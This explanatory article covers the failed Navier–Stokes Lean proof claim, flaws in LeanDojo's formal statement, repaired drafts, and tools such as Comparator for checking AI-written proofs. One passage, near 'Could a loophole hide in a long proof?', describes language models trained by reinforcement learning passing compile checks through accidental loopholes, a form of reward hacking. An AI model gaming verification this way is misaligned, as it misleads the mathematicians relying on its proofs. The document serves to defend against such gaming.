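A function of one number could describe how velocity varies along a line at one moment or over time at one point, but not both. Adding time as a second input would still leave a fluid with one dimension of space, and the incompressibility condition makes such a fluid almost trivial. In one dimension the condition becomes ∂u/∂x = 0, so the velocity must be the same everywhere on the line. Water in a completely full, narrow pipe behaves roughly this way, since none of it can move faster than the water ahead. The transport term u ∂u/∂x and the friction term are then both zero, which removes the parts of the equation that make the real problem hard.

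A three-dimensional fluid can move in far more ways. For example, a whirlpool around a vertical axis can have velocity (−y, x, 0) at the point (x, y, z). Its speed increases with distance from the axis, but its divergence is zero, so the flow is incompressible. No function from ℝ to ℝ can describe this motion. The number of dimensions matters to the problem, and mathematicians have known for decades that smooth flows stay smooth in two dimensions.

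A theorem about these functions could not have solved the prize problem, even if the file had compiled without added axioms. The "lite" in the file's name may mean Budden intended it as a simplified model, which would be a reasonable way to practise.

### The file that compiled

Budden's second public file passed Lean's check, but Rute did not consider it anywhere near complete. A file can be correct and still be far from proving the theorem. For example, a fluid that starts at rest with no outside force can stay at rest, with u = 0 and p = 0 everywhere at all times. Someone could prove in Lean that this satisfies the equations, without a "sorry" or an added axiom. That proof would cover only one starting flow, while alternative A requires a solution for every permitted one.

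Rute also thought that the file used "the sup norm when he meant to use the L2 norm". A norm measures size. The sup norm of a velocity field is essentially its highest speed. The L2 norm is the square root of ∫ |u|² dx, the integral that must stay bounded under Fefferman's energy condition.

The two can be very different. Suppose that fluid moves at a single speed inside a cube and is at rest outside it:

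| Side of the cube | Speed inside (sup norm) | Volume | ∫ \|u\|² dx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 0.000000000001 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

In the first three rows the speed rises a millionfold, but the fast region shrinks so much that the energy stays the same. In the last row the fluid barely moves, but there is so much of it that the energy is a hundred times larger. A real solution would have to be smooth and incompressible, but smoothing the spike and making the fluid circulate would not change the pattern.

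This difference is central to the Navier–Stokes problem. Without an outside force, friction can only reduce a smooth flow's energy, so its L2 norm is easy to bound. The hard part is ruling out a spike that keeps getting taller and narrower. OpenAI's September 2026 paper describes a flow with forcing where this happens, in which the velocity becomes unbounded in a finite time while the kinetic energy stays below a fixed limit. If Budden's file assumed a bound on the sup norm where he meant the L2 norm, it would have assumed the difficult part of the problem.

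Rute was hedging, though, and may have meant a milder mistake about the length of a single velocity vector. If a Lean author writes a velocity as a plain list of three numbers, mathlib takes its size to be the largest of them, ignoring signs. The velocity (3, 4, 0) then has size 4. Its true length is 5, which mathlib gives if the author uses the type for Euclidean space. The mistake would make the energy at that point 16 instead of 25. But the energy would be off by at most a factor of three, so a bounded energy would stay bounded, and the author could fix the file by changing the type. Budden's version errors came from the part of mathlib that controls this choice, so he was evidently working with it at some stage.

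### What he never released

The screenshot, the last item in Rute's summary, showed that Budden was still trying to fix many errors. Other people couldn't run the code from a screenshot, and the number of errors is a poor measure of how close he was to a proof, because one missing import can cause dozens of errors and a single error can mark the place where the central argument should be. The file he sent privately to Glazer doesn't show how close he was either, since nobody in the thread described its mathematics separately.

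Budden could have fixed most of the faults that people found by replacing the proof about exp(−2), changing the norm and rewriting his definitions in three dimensions. But the repaired files would still have lacked an argument that every smooth flow stays smooth, or that some flow breaks down. The assumptions were a more serious fault, because he would have had to prove each of them, and one or more might have been as hard to prove as the original problem.

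More importantly, he never released a complete argument, in Lean or in ordinary mathematical writing. He posted equations with his first file, but nobody in the thread could point to a document that led from a starting flow to a conclusion about all later times.

This limited what specialists in fluid equations could do. The forum's members could find errors in the code, but Olšák said he didn't understand differential equations well enough to judge how meaningful the results in the compiled file were, and Rute said the subject wasn't his field. A written proof would have let a specialist look for the step that controls the highest speed and check whether it works. OpenAI's paper, for example, has a physical description of the blowup and an outline of about 18 pages before the detailed construction begins, while Budden provided nothing comparable.

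## Why was the formal statement he was aiming at also broken?

Even a complete argument about fluids would not have given Budden the Lean proof he promised. He said he was using the LeanDojo statement, which was false for reasons unrelated to fluids, so it could have no valid Lean proof. The mistakes were not his. The statement was already nine months old when he made his claim, and Lean experts had warned its author about two of its three flaws in the week it came out.

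### Where the statement came from

On 17 March 2025, Joseph (2025), in *Formalization of the Millennium Prize Problems*, announced a collection of Lean statements of all seven Millennium problems. The collection's citation file gives his full name, Robert Joseph George, and lists the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar as co-author. The collection appeared under the name of LeanDojo, a group that applies machine learning to proving theorems in Lean. Jason Rute later remarked on how official it looked.

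Joseph wrote that he was not a mathematician and asked people to report inaccuracies. The original project description, preserved in the *leanmillenniumprizeproblems* entry of Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, repeats this warning. But it also labels the Navier–Stokes statement for a fluid filling all of space "Complete" and gives it five stars out of five. The stars measured how many of the necessary definitions were in place, "assuming the definitions are correct". A reader could easily mistake them for a rating of accuracy. In January 2026 Elliot Glazer called the rating "quite irresponsible" because too few people had examined the statement.

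Joseph had asked friends who work on differential equations to verify the formal statement, but the worst mistakes were about how Lean works, and a fluids specialist who didn't know Lean would probably have missed them. Tomas Skrivan remembered the collection as mostly AI-generated. The description lists GitHub Copilot, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the tools, but doesn't specify how much of the Navier–Stokes file Copilot generated.

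The Lean community's forum found problems within two hours. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, noticed that the final statement was about one starting flow at a time, when it should have been about all of them. The next day Joseph proposed this version, which was still in use in January 2026:

```
def MillenniumProblemStatement : Prop :=
  (∀ problem : MillenniumProblem, ExistenceOfSmoothSolution problem) ∨
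  (∃ problem : MillenniumProblem, BreakdownOfSmoothSolution problem)
```

A "problem" here is a choice of viscosity, starting flow and outside force, and ∨ means "or". The statement means that either every permitted choice has a smooth solution that lasts forever, or some choice leads to a breakdown. The trouble was in the definitions behind the long names and in the "or", although the statement sounds close to the real question.

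### A lifetime that had to equal infinity

In LeanDojo's file, a solution was a bundle of several things, including a velocity, a pressure, a lifetime T, a region of space and time, and proofs that the equations held in that region. Existence meant that some solution had an infinite lifetime:

```
def ExistenceOfSmoothSolution (problem : MillenniumProblem) : Prop :=
  ∃ sol : SmoothSolution problem.nse, sol.T = (⊤ : WithTop ℝ)
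```

The symbol ⊤ stands for infinity, and WithTop ℝ is the real numbers with infinity added. But the file stored T as an ordinary real number. To compare T with ⊤, Lean automatically converts T to WithTop ℝ without changing its value. T is therefore still finite, so the equation T = ⊤ is false for every solution.

Even for a fluid that stays at rest forever, the definition allowed a lifetime of 1 or a million, but never infinity. It therefore implied that no fluid has a smooth solution for all time.

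Skrivan spotted this on 2 January 2026 while reading the file on his phone, and described it in Freeman's thread. Seventy-five minutes later Mirek Olšák posted a proof, only a few lines long, that no solution can meet this definition. He had compiled it against a copy of LeanDojo's code. The proof depends on a fact that takes one line in Lean:

```
example (T : ℝ) : (T : WithTop ℝ) ≠ ⊤ := by simp
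```

In English, a real number T does not equal infinity even after Lean converts it to the larger type. The command simp runs Lean's general-purpose simplifier, which can prove this without help.

To prove his theorem, `no_smooth_solution`, Olšák assumed that a solution of the required kind exists. He replaced the name `ExistenceOfSmoothSolution` with its definition and split the assumption into the solution itself and the claim that its lifetime equals infinity. He then used `simp` to reduce that claim to a contradiction, which completed the proof.

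The proof doesn't involve velocity, pressure or viscosity. Other members competed to shorten it, and Eric Wieser suggested replacing all of it with the single command `nofun`, which makes Lean confirm that an assumption can't hold.

Giving T the type WithTop ℝ would have fixed this mistake, but that change alone would have made the statement worse because of a flaw in how the file handled the region.

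### A region that anyone could change

A solution has to satisfy the equations everywhere in space and at every time during its life. LeanDojo's file tried to express this with a line that Skrivan had quoted in March 2025:

```
domain : Set (Euc ℝ (n+1)) := {x | 0 ≤ x 0 ∧ x 0 < T}
```

With n = 3, each point x has four coordinates, and the one Lean calls "x 0" is time. The line describes all of space from time 0 up to time T, which is the right region. But in a Lean structure the part after := is only a default, and anyone who creates a solution can replace it. A smaller example shows the effect:

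```
structure Exam where
  questions : List Nat := [1, 2, 3]

def myExam : Exam := { questions := [] }
```

An exam normally has questions 1, 2 and 3, but Lean accepts myExam, which has none. If passing means answering every question correctly, everybody passes myExam, since there is no question to get wrong.

The same thing happens if someone sets a solution's region to the empty set (∅). The file required that, at every point of the region, the Navier–Stokes equation hold, the fluid be incompressible, and the velocity and pressure be smooth. An empty region has no points, so any velocity and pressure satisfy these conditions.

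Olšák used this to show that breakdown never occurs. Judging from his proof, LeanDojo's definition of breakdown required a solution with a finite lifetime that no other solution outlasts. In a theorem named no_breakdown, he showed that every solution has a longer-lived rival. In outline, he built the rival like this:

```
{ sol with
    domain := ∅        -- a region with no points
    T := sol.T + 1     -- a longer lifetime
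    ... }              -- five short proofs
```

Here sol is any solution, and Lean ignores the notes after the dashes. The words "sol with" copy the solution, including its velocity, except for the entries that follow. The copy has an empty region and a lifetime one unit longer. linarith, a tool for simple inequalities, proves that the new lifetime is positive. The simplifier then proves the four conditions on the fluid, which hold automatically because the region contains no points, and confirms that T + 1 is greater than T.

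Suppose a flow blows up at time 3, so no smooth solution continues past that time. In LeanDojo's file, someone could copy the solution, make its region empty and declare a lifetime of 4, then do the same for 5. So even a genuine blowup, like the one OpenAI's AI system found in September 2026, would not have counted as a breakdown.

The lifetime mistake happened to keep the same trick from proving existence, because T is still a real number even when the region is empty. If somebody had fixed only the lifetime, they could probably have "solved" every case by freezing the starting flow in place, choosing an empty region and setting T to infinity. In March 2025, Skrivan warned Joseph that "you can claim $1M by setting domain to an empty set". Joseph asked how best to fix it, and nobody in the thread replied.

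Morrison had pointed out the same misuse of defaults in another part of the file, the entry nse, which holds the equations to be solved. Its default took the viscosity, force and starting flow from the rest of the problem. An author could replace that default, list one starting flow and solve the equations for a different one. Joseph promised a correction, and in January Olšák found what looked like an attempted fix in the project's history, but it had not helped much.

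### The trouble with "existence or breakdown"

Suppose Joseph had defined existence and breakdown correctly. The final statement would still have been a poor target, because it joined them with "or".

If breakdown is exactly the failure of existence, then "existence or breakdown" has the form "P or not P", which is true for any statement P, like "It will rain tomorrow or it won't". Lean has this principle built in as Classical.em, short for excluded middle, which proves the statement in one step without settling which side is true. Mario Carneiro raised this point on the day of Joseph's announcement. Morrison agreed, and replied that "you have to pick one in order to win the prize".

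The official alternatives A and C are not exact opposites, but "A or C" is easy to prove all the same, because a breakdown without an outside force also counts for C. The only complication is that a breakdown at one viscosity has to yield one at every other, which takes a short calculation. If u(x, t) and p(x, t) solve the equations with viscosity ν and no force, then for any positive number λ

v(x, t) = λ u(x, λt) and q(x, t) = λ² p(x, λt)

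solve them with viscosity λν, since every term in the equation is multiplied by λ². With λ = 2, for example, the same flow runs twice as fast in a fluid with twice the viscosity. Smooth solutions remain smooth under this change, so a starting flow that breaks down at one viscosity gives one that breaks down at any other. The maintainers of the LeanDojo collection have since put a proof along these lines into Lean. Their project description, Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, on the Lean package index Reservoir, stresses that it needs no fluid dynamics.

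Johan Commelin, who helps maintain mathlib, told Joseph that an "or" was acceptable only if the proof had to begin with Or.inl or Or.inr, the Lean commands for proving the left or right side. That rule would have forced a solver to choose which side to prove. But Lean accepts any valid proof, however it begins, so a person would have had to enforce the rule.

Replacing "or" with a Lean type that has one label for each alternative doesn't help either, as Reservoir explains. An author can tell Lean to use the label for A if A is true and another label if it isn't, without finding out which applies. The simplest solution is to state each alternative as its own theorem and ask for a proof of one.

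### Olšák's mock solution

A correct "existence or breakdown" statement would have been too easy to prove. LeanDojo's version was impossible to prove because its mistakes in the lifetime and the region made both alternatives false. At 00:42 on 3 January, Olšák posted a file that he called a "full end-to-end Lean solution" and jokingly advised people to forget Budden and invest in Olšák's own AI company, if he had one.

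His two theorems do almost all the work. This is one way to combine them:

```
example (still : MillenniumProblem) : ¬ MillenniumProblemStatement := by
  rintro (h | ⟨problem, h⟩)
  · exact no_smooth_solution still (h still)
  · exact no_breakdown problem h
```

The proof uses `rintro` to assume that the statement is true and split its "or" into two cases. In the first case, every problem has an eternal solution. Applying this to the problem `still` contradicts `no_smooth_solution`. In the second, some problem leads to a breakdown, which contradicts `no_breakdown`.

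LeanDojo's existence statement is false only if at least one valid problem exists. If there were none, "every problem has a solution" would be true because no problem could lack one, and the statement would be provable. The breakdown side doesn't need a separate example, because it already asserts that a problem exists. A fluid with viscosity 1 that starts at rest, with no outside force, should be a valid problem, since it meets all the official conditions on smoothness, incompressibility and decay. Either way, the answer would not depend on how fluids behave.

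The mock solution doesn't resolve the prize problem. In English, its conclusion would be that not every flow stays smooth and that no flow ever breaks down, which is a contradiction. Olšák had written earlier that evening that a trick of this kind was a sign that something was "really wrong about the formal statement", not a formal solution. Wieser put the proofs in a public repository with "misformalization" in its name.

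### Could a loophole hide in a long proof?

Skrivan's worry that an AI model might bury such a trick in a long, impressive proof was reasonable. Taken separately, Olšák's theorems look much more convincing than his mock solution. Read plainly, no_breakdown seems to mean that no smooth flow ever breaks down, which is global regularity, the result Budden probably claimed. A file could contain thousands of lines of plausible estimates and end with that theorem, or with no_smooth_solution for the opposite answer. Either way, it would compile without a "sorry", and "#print axioms" would list nothing unusual.

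Eric Vergo thought people should expect this from language models. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its output passes a check. If the check is whether a Lean file compiles, a proof that uses an accidental loophole earns the same reward as real mathematics. He said people had already withdrawn some results for related reasons.

In the forum's December discussion of standards, Rute said the simplest trick he could think of was to put contradictory assumptions before the theorem. He considered such exploits rare so far. Lean's developers were testing a tool called Comparator, which checks a submitted proof against a trusted copy of the statement so that nobody can change the statement unnoticed. But the tool can't help if the trusted copy is itself wrong. Five days before Skrivan noticed the lifetime mistake, Rute named LeanDojo's collection as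 one of two that came close to providing suitable copies, though he had reservations about both. Boris Alexeev, in the same discussion, thought misformalization was the biggest problem when nobody was trying to cheat.

At one point in December, traders on the play-money market *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim* put a 24% chance on the claim failing through a "wrong problem / formalization error", a category that included a file that compiled but proved something trivial.

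Kevin Buzzard didn't expect such a trick to harm Lean's reputation. He pointed out that the community had never formally endorsed LeanDojo's collection and that people in the March thread had already exposed many of its problems. Rute trusted experts to expose any trick in a proof of a Millennium problem and expected them to build new tools if they had to. He added that no journal or prize committee would be quick to accept a Lean proof until the Lean community was happy with it.

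The events of that night support them, at least for a famous problem. Olšák's mock solution came less than four hours after Skrivan's first message about the statement. Even when a proof is long, a sceptical reader can skip the steps, because Lean checks them, and go straight to the final theorem and the definitions it uses, which in this case were short. Skrivan and Olšák found every flaw without seeing a proof from Budden.

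It is less reassuring that the mistake was still there when Budden's claim drew Skrivan back to the file, since his warning about the empty region had been public since March 2025. Without the publicity around Budden's claim, the mistake might have stayed much longer. This fits Rute's greater concern about minor theorems.

### The repairs

Olšák was unsure what to write to LeanDojo. He and Skrivan had found three flaws before looking into the deeper mathematics, and he suspected that experts would have to rewrite the whole statement. Wieser thought a report would be valuable anyway, and Olšák filed one on 3 January.

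According to the project's history on Reservoir, LeanDojo closed the empty-region loophole in April 2026, three months after Olšák's report. A second report led the maintainers to remove the "or" in June. The "or" came back in July, and they removed it again in September.

The file now states Fefferman's alternatives A to D as four separate propositions, and a solver must prove one of them using only Lean's three standard axioms and no "sorry". The velocity and pressure must be smooth on all of ℝ³ × [0, ∞), so the file no longer needs to compare a lifetime with infinity.

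A review in September found further mistakes. The statement had required the wrong order of smoothness, and the maintainers corrected it to infinitely differentiable. It had also applied the equations at time zero using an ordinary time derivative, which depends on the velocity just before that moment as well as just after it, but the problem doesn't define any flow before time zero. The equations now apply only at later times. This doesn't weaken the statement, because a smooth solution that satisfies them at all later times must also satisfy them at time zero, if the derivative there is calculated using only the velocity from time zero onward.

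Other problems in the collection had similar faults. The file for P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, used an encoding that put every problem in the quickly checkable class. In the file for the Hodge conjecture, a problem about geometric shapes defined by equations, Buzzard proved that none of the shapes had any points over the complex numbers. The formal conjecture was therefore true only because the shapes were empty. Fixing that alone would have made it false, because of a second mistake. The maintainers now warn that the statements for Hodge and for Yang–Mills, a problem from quantum physics, are not valid targets.

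They have also started testing the statements themselves. Anyone who changes one should add a Lean file showing that the new version is not trivially provable or refutable. The Navier–Stokes tests include the easy proof of the "or" statement, so anyone considering restoring it again can see in the same project why it was removed.

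## How can the problem be stated so that a checked proof would count?

LeanDojo's maintainers took months to repair their statement, and forum members didn't wait for them. On 3 January 2026 Jason Rute suggested in Freeman's thread that someone should also write a correct version "somewhere more official", either in mathlib or in Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures. Yaël Dillies, who reviews submissions to Formal Conjectures, expected a volunteer to take it on within a few weeks. Tomas Skrivan posted a draft three hours later.

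### Skrivan's draft

The draft begins with the conditions on the starting flow, v₀. (The forum's archive has lost some of the symbols in his code, and the extracts here restore them.)

```
structure InitialVelocityCondition (v₀ : ℝ³ → ℝ³) : Prop where
  smooth : ContDiff ℝ ∞ v₀
  decay : ∀ n : ℕ, ∀ K > 0, ∃ C : ℝ, ∀ x,
    ‖iteratedFDeriv ℝ n v₀ x‖ ≤ C / (1 + ‖x‖)^K
```

The two lines are the official smoothness and decay conditions. Fefferman's text bounds each partial derivative separately, while the Lean version uses iteratedFDeriv to combine all the derivatives of order n and bounds their overall size. Skrivan wasn't sure the two versions matched word for word, but thought they should be equivalent. They are, because there are only finitely many partial derivatives of each order, so switching between the versions changes only the constant C.

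A longer block defines a solution. Its central lines are the equations, and this is what each part of them means:

| Lean code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `deriv (v x ·) t` | Rate of change of the velocity at a fixed point |
| `fderiv ℝ (v · t) x (v x t)` | Transport term |
| `- rho⁻¹ • gradient (p · t) x` | Pressure force |
| `nu • Δ (v · t) x` | Friction |
| `f x t` | Outside force |
| `div (v · t) x = 0` | Incompressibility |
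| `v x 0 = v₀ x` | The flow starts from v₀ |

Here "v x ·" is the velocity at a fixed point as time varies, and "v · t" is the velocity across all of space at a fixed time. The draft sets the sum of the first two terms equal to the sum of the three forces. Fefferman's version omits the density rho, which makes no difference because a constant density can be absorbed into the pressure.

Unlike LeanDojo's file, the draft doesn't let someone writing a proof choose the time span or region in which the solution must hold. The equations must hold at every point x and every time t > 0, and two more lines require v and p to be smooth from time zero onwards.

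The energy condition also takes two lines:

```
  integrable : ∀ t ≥ 0, Integrable (‖v · t‖^2)
  globallyBoundedEnergy : ∃ E, ∀ t ≥ 0, (∫ x : ℝ³, ‖v x t‖^2) < E
```

The first line is needed because Lean gives an integral the value zero when the true integral is infinite or undefined. With the second line alone, a uniform wind blowing through all of space would have zero energy and pass the test. The first line excludes this flow by requiring the integral to exist.

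Skrivan finished with two theorems, each with "sorry" in place of a proof. One was existence without forcing (alternative A), and the other was breakdown with forcing allowed (alternative C).

### The missing condition

The Clay Institute requires the starting flow to have zero divergence. Skrivan's draft required this of the solution at every later time but not of v₀, and nobody in the thread pointed it out. The omission makes "breakdown" easy to prove. Take a flow that points in the same direction everywhere and fades away from the origin:

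v₀(x) = (exp(−|x|²), 0, 0)

It is smooth, and it and its derivatives decay faster than any power of the distance, so it meets both of the draft's conditions. Its divergence is

∂/∂x₁ exp(−|x|²) = −2x₁ exp(−|x|²),

which is about −0.74 at the point (1, 0, 0). The fluid there is piling up, because it arrives from the left faster than it leaves to the right.

Suppose a solution starts from this flow, v₀, with no outside force. Its divergence is zero at every time after zero. The solution is also smooth down to time zero, so its divergence can't jump and must be zero there too. But the divergence of v₀ is not zero everywhere, so no such solution exists. This is enough to prove the draft's breakdown theorem, and it also disproves the draft's existence theorem. Neither argument depends on the viscosity or on anything difficult about fluids.

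The draft's condition on the force was also slightly too weak because it bounded the force's derivatives in space but not in time. It allowed a force such as e^(−t) sin(e^(2t)) exp(−|x|²) in one direction, which fades while oscillating ever faster. Fefferman's conditions exclude this force because its time derivative grows. This gap probably mattered much less, since a solver could smoothly switch off the force once the flow had broken down.

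Skrivan had posted the code for comment, and said afterwards that he should check the Clay Institute's wording. He submitted a version to Formal Conjectures 83 minutes after posting the draft. The version that DeepMind merged follows Fefferman's numbered conditions and closes both gaps by requiring the initial velocity to be divergence-free and bounding the force's derivatives in space and time together. It also drops the density and applies the equations at time zero using a derivative taken only forward in time, which settles a point Skrivan had been unsure about. The file includes small tests of its definitions, such as proofs that a constant flow has zero divergence.

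Eric Wieser had proposed a more demanding test, which was to state the known results that Fefferman mentions alongside the open problem. He argued that AI systems would probably prove those results long before they made progress on the open problem, and would expose mistakes on the way. One such result is that a smooth solution exists for at least a short time. Under the draft's definitions, it would have been false for the flow above, so anyone who tried to prove it would have found the missing condition. Skrivan left this test to others because he thought some of the results might need mathematics that mathlib didn't yet have.

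### Why there are four theorems

Skrivan didn't know how to write "prove either existence or breakdown" in Lean, since the forum had just seen how an "or" could make the problem trivial. Mirek Olšák asked whether one was simply the negation of the other. Skrivan thought not, because A sets the force to zero and C doesn't. There are four combinations to consider:

| | C is true | C is false |
|---|---|---|
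| **A is true** | Unforced flows stay smooth, but some forced flow breaks down | No flow breaks down, with or without a force |
| **A is false** | Some flow breaks down even without a force | Impossible |

OpenAI's proof of C in September 2026 rules out the right-hand column but leaves open which of the two rows is correct.

Dillies suggested the format that Formal Conjectures then used for yes-or-no questions:

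```
theorem question : answer(sorry) ↔ P := sorry
```

The solver replaces the first "sorry" with True or False and the second with a proof. Olšák objected that the Clay Institute's alternatives are four conjectures, not questions. Skrivan agreed, because the official text does not provide for answering any of them with "false". The format also let a solver fill in P itself as the answer. Since "P if and only if P" is true whatever P is, somebody has to check that the answer is True or False. Formal Conjectures has since replaced the format. Skrivan wrote out all four alternatives separately, as Wieser had advised.

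OpenAI later used this statement for its Lean proof of C and D. According to the collection's own paper, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), OpenAI changed only the statement's imports, labels and notation. This helped readers considerably, because DeepMind had published the statement months before the proof, so OpenAI couldn't have shaped it to fit.

### Separating the statement from the proof

A correct statement is useful only if the solver proves that exact statement. An ordinary Lean file mixes the statement with the proof, and code above a theorem can change its meaning. The Lean community's guide warns that an author can override the natural numbers or basic arithmetic and then "prove" something that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

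In December 2025, in the thread on standards that Rute had opened, he argued for challenge files. A challenge file contains only the agreed statement, with "sorry" as its proof, and someone other than the solver writes or approves it. The solver supplies a second file with the same statement and a real proof. A minimal pair looks like this:

```
-- the challenge file
theorem adding_nothing (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := sorry

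-- the solution file
theorem adding_nothing (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl
```

The theorem is that adding zero to a natural number leaves it unchanged, and "rfl" proves it by having Lean work out both sides. A reader only needs to read the challenge file to know what the solver has proved.

Comparator, a tool by the Lean developer Henrik Böving, compares such files automatically. According to its documentation, *Comparator*, it builds each file in a sandbox, which restricts what the code can do to the rest of the computer. It then checks that the two statements, and all the definitions they depend on, match. Next it checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and finally it runs the whole proof through Lean's kernel. Users can add a second, independently written kernel, nanoda. Böving (2025) told the forum in October that Comparator did a similar job to SafeVerify, an earlier checker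 by the forum member GasStationManager.

An older tool, lean4checker, deals with a narrower problem. Niels Voss said in the standards thread that in 2023 Jannis Limperg had found a way to get a false theorem past "#print axioms" by tampering with Lean's internal records. Sebastian Ullrich suggested sending the compiled results back through Lean without rerunning the code that produced them, and Voss believed this idea led to lean4checker.

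Each check has a different blind spot:

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Build the whole project | Errors, missing files, incompatible versions | Gaps marked "sorry", added axioms, a wrong statement |
| "#print axioms" | Added axioms, "sorry", native_decide | Unproved assumptions written into the theorem, tampering with Lean's records |
| lean4checker | Results that bypassed the kernel | A wrong statement, a bug in the kernel |
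| SafeVerify or Comparator | A solution that changes the agreed statement or uses forbidden axioms | A mistake in the agreed statement |
| A second kernel | A bug in only one of the kernels | A bug that both share, a wrong statement |
| Human review of definitions | A statement that means the wrong thing | Whatever the reviewers overlook |

Skrivan's first draft shows why the last row matters. If somebody had used the draft as a challenge file, a Lean version of the argument about exp(−|x|²) would have passed every automatic check in the table.

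In December 2025 hardly anyone was using these tools together. When Rute (2025) asked the forum *Does anyone use Comparator?*, nobody who replied had used it to check their own results. Boris Alexeev, who had used AI to solve several of Paul Erdős's problems, checked proofs by hand or with a script he described as easily exploitable. Thomas Zhu said the team behind the AI prover Seed-Prover had its own, cruder checks. On 2 January, while Skrivan and Olšák were critiquing the LeanDojo statement, James Hanson spent the evening trying to run Comparator and succeeded only after switching to an older version of Lean. Three days later Kim Morrison published a Comparator release matched to the latest version of Lean and automated future releases.

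Alexeev was also put off by one of Comparator's conditions, that nobody had already compiled the solution on the same machine. Anyone developing a proof does this constantly. Böving explained that a malicious solution could alter the challenge file when it ran. Rute thought such an attack was beyond nearly all Lean users and the AI systems of the time, and that it would be a mistake to give up reasonable security because perfect security was impractical.

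How much protection is reasonable depends on who might try to get a false proof accepted. Timothy Chow distinguished a government with almost unlimited resources, an AI model that exploits subtle bugs without malicious intent, and a person who refuses to admit a mistake. Better software does little to stop the last. Kevin Buzzard expected cranks to ignore any guidance and believe their language models, which are trained to be agreeable. Patrick Stevens suggested adding a copy button to the Lean community's guide, so that people could tell a claimant to paste the guide into the model. The model might then identify its own proof as incomplete.

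### The standards in late 2026

By February 2026 the advice was more definite. Hatfield (2026) described to the forum a home-made test for AI proofs, which rejected any file containing one of 19 banned words and then checked the axioms of the rest. Johan Commelin replied that Comparator was "the recommended way to verify AI-generated proofs". Lean's official leaderboard for AI systems now uses Comparator to check every solution automatically, and OpenAI supplied Comparator challenge files with its Navier–Stokes proof.

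The standards had their biggest test in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read. Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published four criteria for AI-written Lean proofs on his blog (KIberblick, *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*, 2026). The statement must be correct, the code must compile, the code must prove that statement, and the proof must be valid.

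A day after the release, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof met all four. Experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of mathlib. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Volunteers had written a challenge file that imported only mathlib, and two independent tools, including Comparator, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Several kernels then accepted the proof.

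Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded similar checks within hours of the announcement. He also confirmed that all 8,322 mathlib files in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which rules out a doctored definition in the library. Eleven months earlier, Elliot Glazer had imagined a website where anyone could paste in a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis and see either congratulations or the first error, and the community did much the same job by hand in a day.

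Checking the proof itself has also become more robust. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a spike that year in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers, as AI models became very good at looking for them. He had not seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being told to. Lean's developers responded to the bugs by encouraging more independent checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner wrote one, con-leche, that is itself formally verified.

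### Theorems that nobody is watching

None of this helps much with the "little theorems" that worried Rute more, which Chow thought were considerably harder to deal with. Experts can agree in advance on one Lean statement of a famous conjecture and reuse it for every claim, but a lemma in a new preprint has no agreed statement. A referee therefore has to compare the author's Lean code with the author's English, even if the author is honest and helpful. Glazer said that such a referee would be confused about what to check, and that the best available advice was probably to consult a Lean expert. Honest authors can also make mistakes, and Alexeev admitted that he had posted proofs without realising that they used native_decide.

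As a partial remedy, Rute proposed that authors write a challenge file after finishing a proof and run Comparator on the pair. The referee could then inspect a short statement instead of the whole project, but would still have to understand the definitions. The record of Formal Conjectures suggests that people often get those wrong.

The collection now has 7,559 statements. Experts review every submission, and AI systems regularly try to prove or disprove the statements. Dillies nevertheless admitted in January to having merged wrong statements the week before. *Formal Conjectures* reports 291 corrected misformalizations. In nearly half, the Lean version misrepresented the source, as with the missing divergence condition. Another third came from Lean's own conventions. For example, one definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but Lean gives every polynomial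 infinitely many coefficients, with zeros above its degree, so no polynomial qualified.

The paper also reports an audit of 100 statements drawn at random from those not labelled as open problems. At least 14 did not match their source. Seven of these were still valid problems and no easier than the originals. Four were impossible to prove as written. The other three were weaker than intended, so a system could have proved them without proving the intended result.

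## Why did mathematicians think the chance of real progress was negligible?

Several members wrote in Freeman's thread as if Budden had no chance, though nobody put a number on it. On 2 January Eric Wieser thought that someone who engaged with Budden at the right moment could plausibly win $10,000, or at least a $1,000 donation to charity, even if it was a poor use of academic time.

The critics expected little because they thought the files were poor and Budden's link to DeepMind's research on fluids was weak. They said little about how hard the problem is or how many earlier proofs had failed, perhaps because they took both for granted. That background, which comes from the wider literature, justified low expectations before Budden had released anything.

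### What the files were evidence of

Kevin Buzzard dismissed the claim on the first day because the code didn't compile. On its own, this is weak evidence about the mathematics, since someone with a correct argument on paper could easily write bad Lean code.

But that person would normally show people the paper. If Mirek Olšák was right that nobody had run the first file, Budden had skipped the easiest check available, so readers had little reason to trust the harder steps.

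The later file that did compile was evidence that Budden was learning Lean, which is different from progress on Navier–Stokes.

### Why the energy law is not enough

Much of the problem's difficulty comes from a simple rule about scale. Suppose u(x, t) and p(x, t) solve the equations with no outside force. Then for any positive number λ, so do

u_λ(x, t) = λ u(λx, λ²t) and p_λ(x, t) = λ² p(λx, λ²t).

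Barker and Prange (2022), two specialists in these equations, give this rule in a set of lecture slides. It works because every term in the equation grows by the same factor, λ³. The viscosity stays the same, so the rule compares two flows in the same fluid. With λ = 1,000, it turns a whirlpool a metre wide into one a millimetre wide:

| | Original flow | Rescaled flow |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 1 m | 1 mm |
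| Speed | 1 m/s | 1,000 m/s |
| Time for fluid to cross it | 1 second | 1 millionth of a second |
| Energy, ∫ \|u\|² dx | 1 unit | 0.001 units |

The speed is a thousand times higher, so its square is a million times larger. But the volume is a billion times smaller, which leaves a thousandth of the energy. In general, the energy is multiplied by λ² × λ⁻³ = 1/λ, so a much more violent flow can have much less energy.

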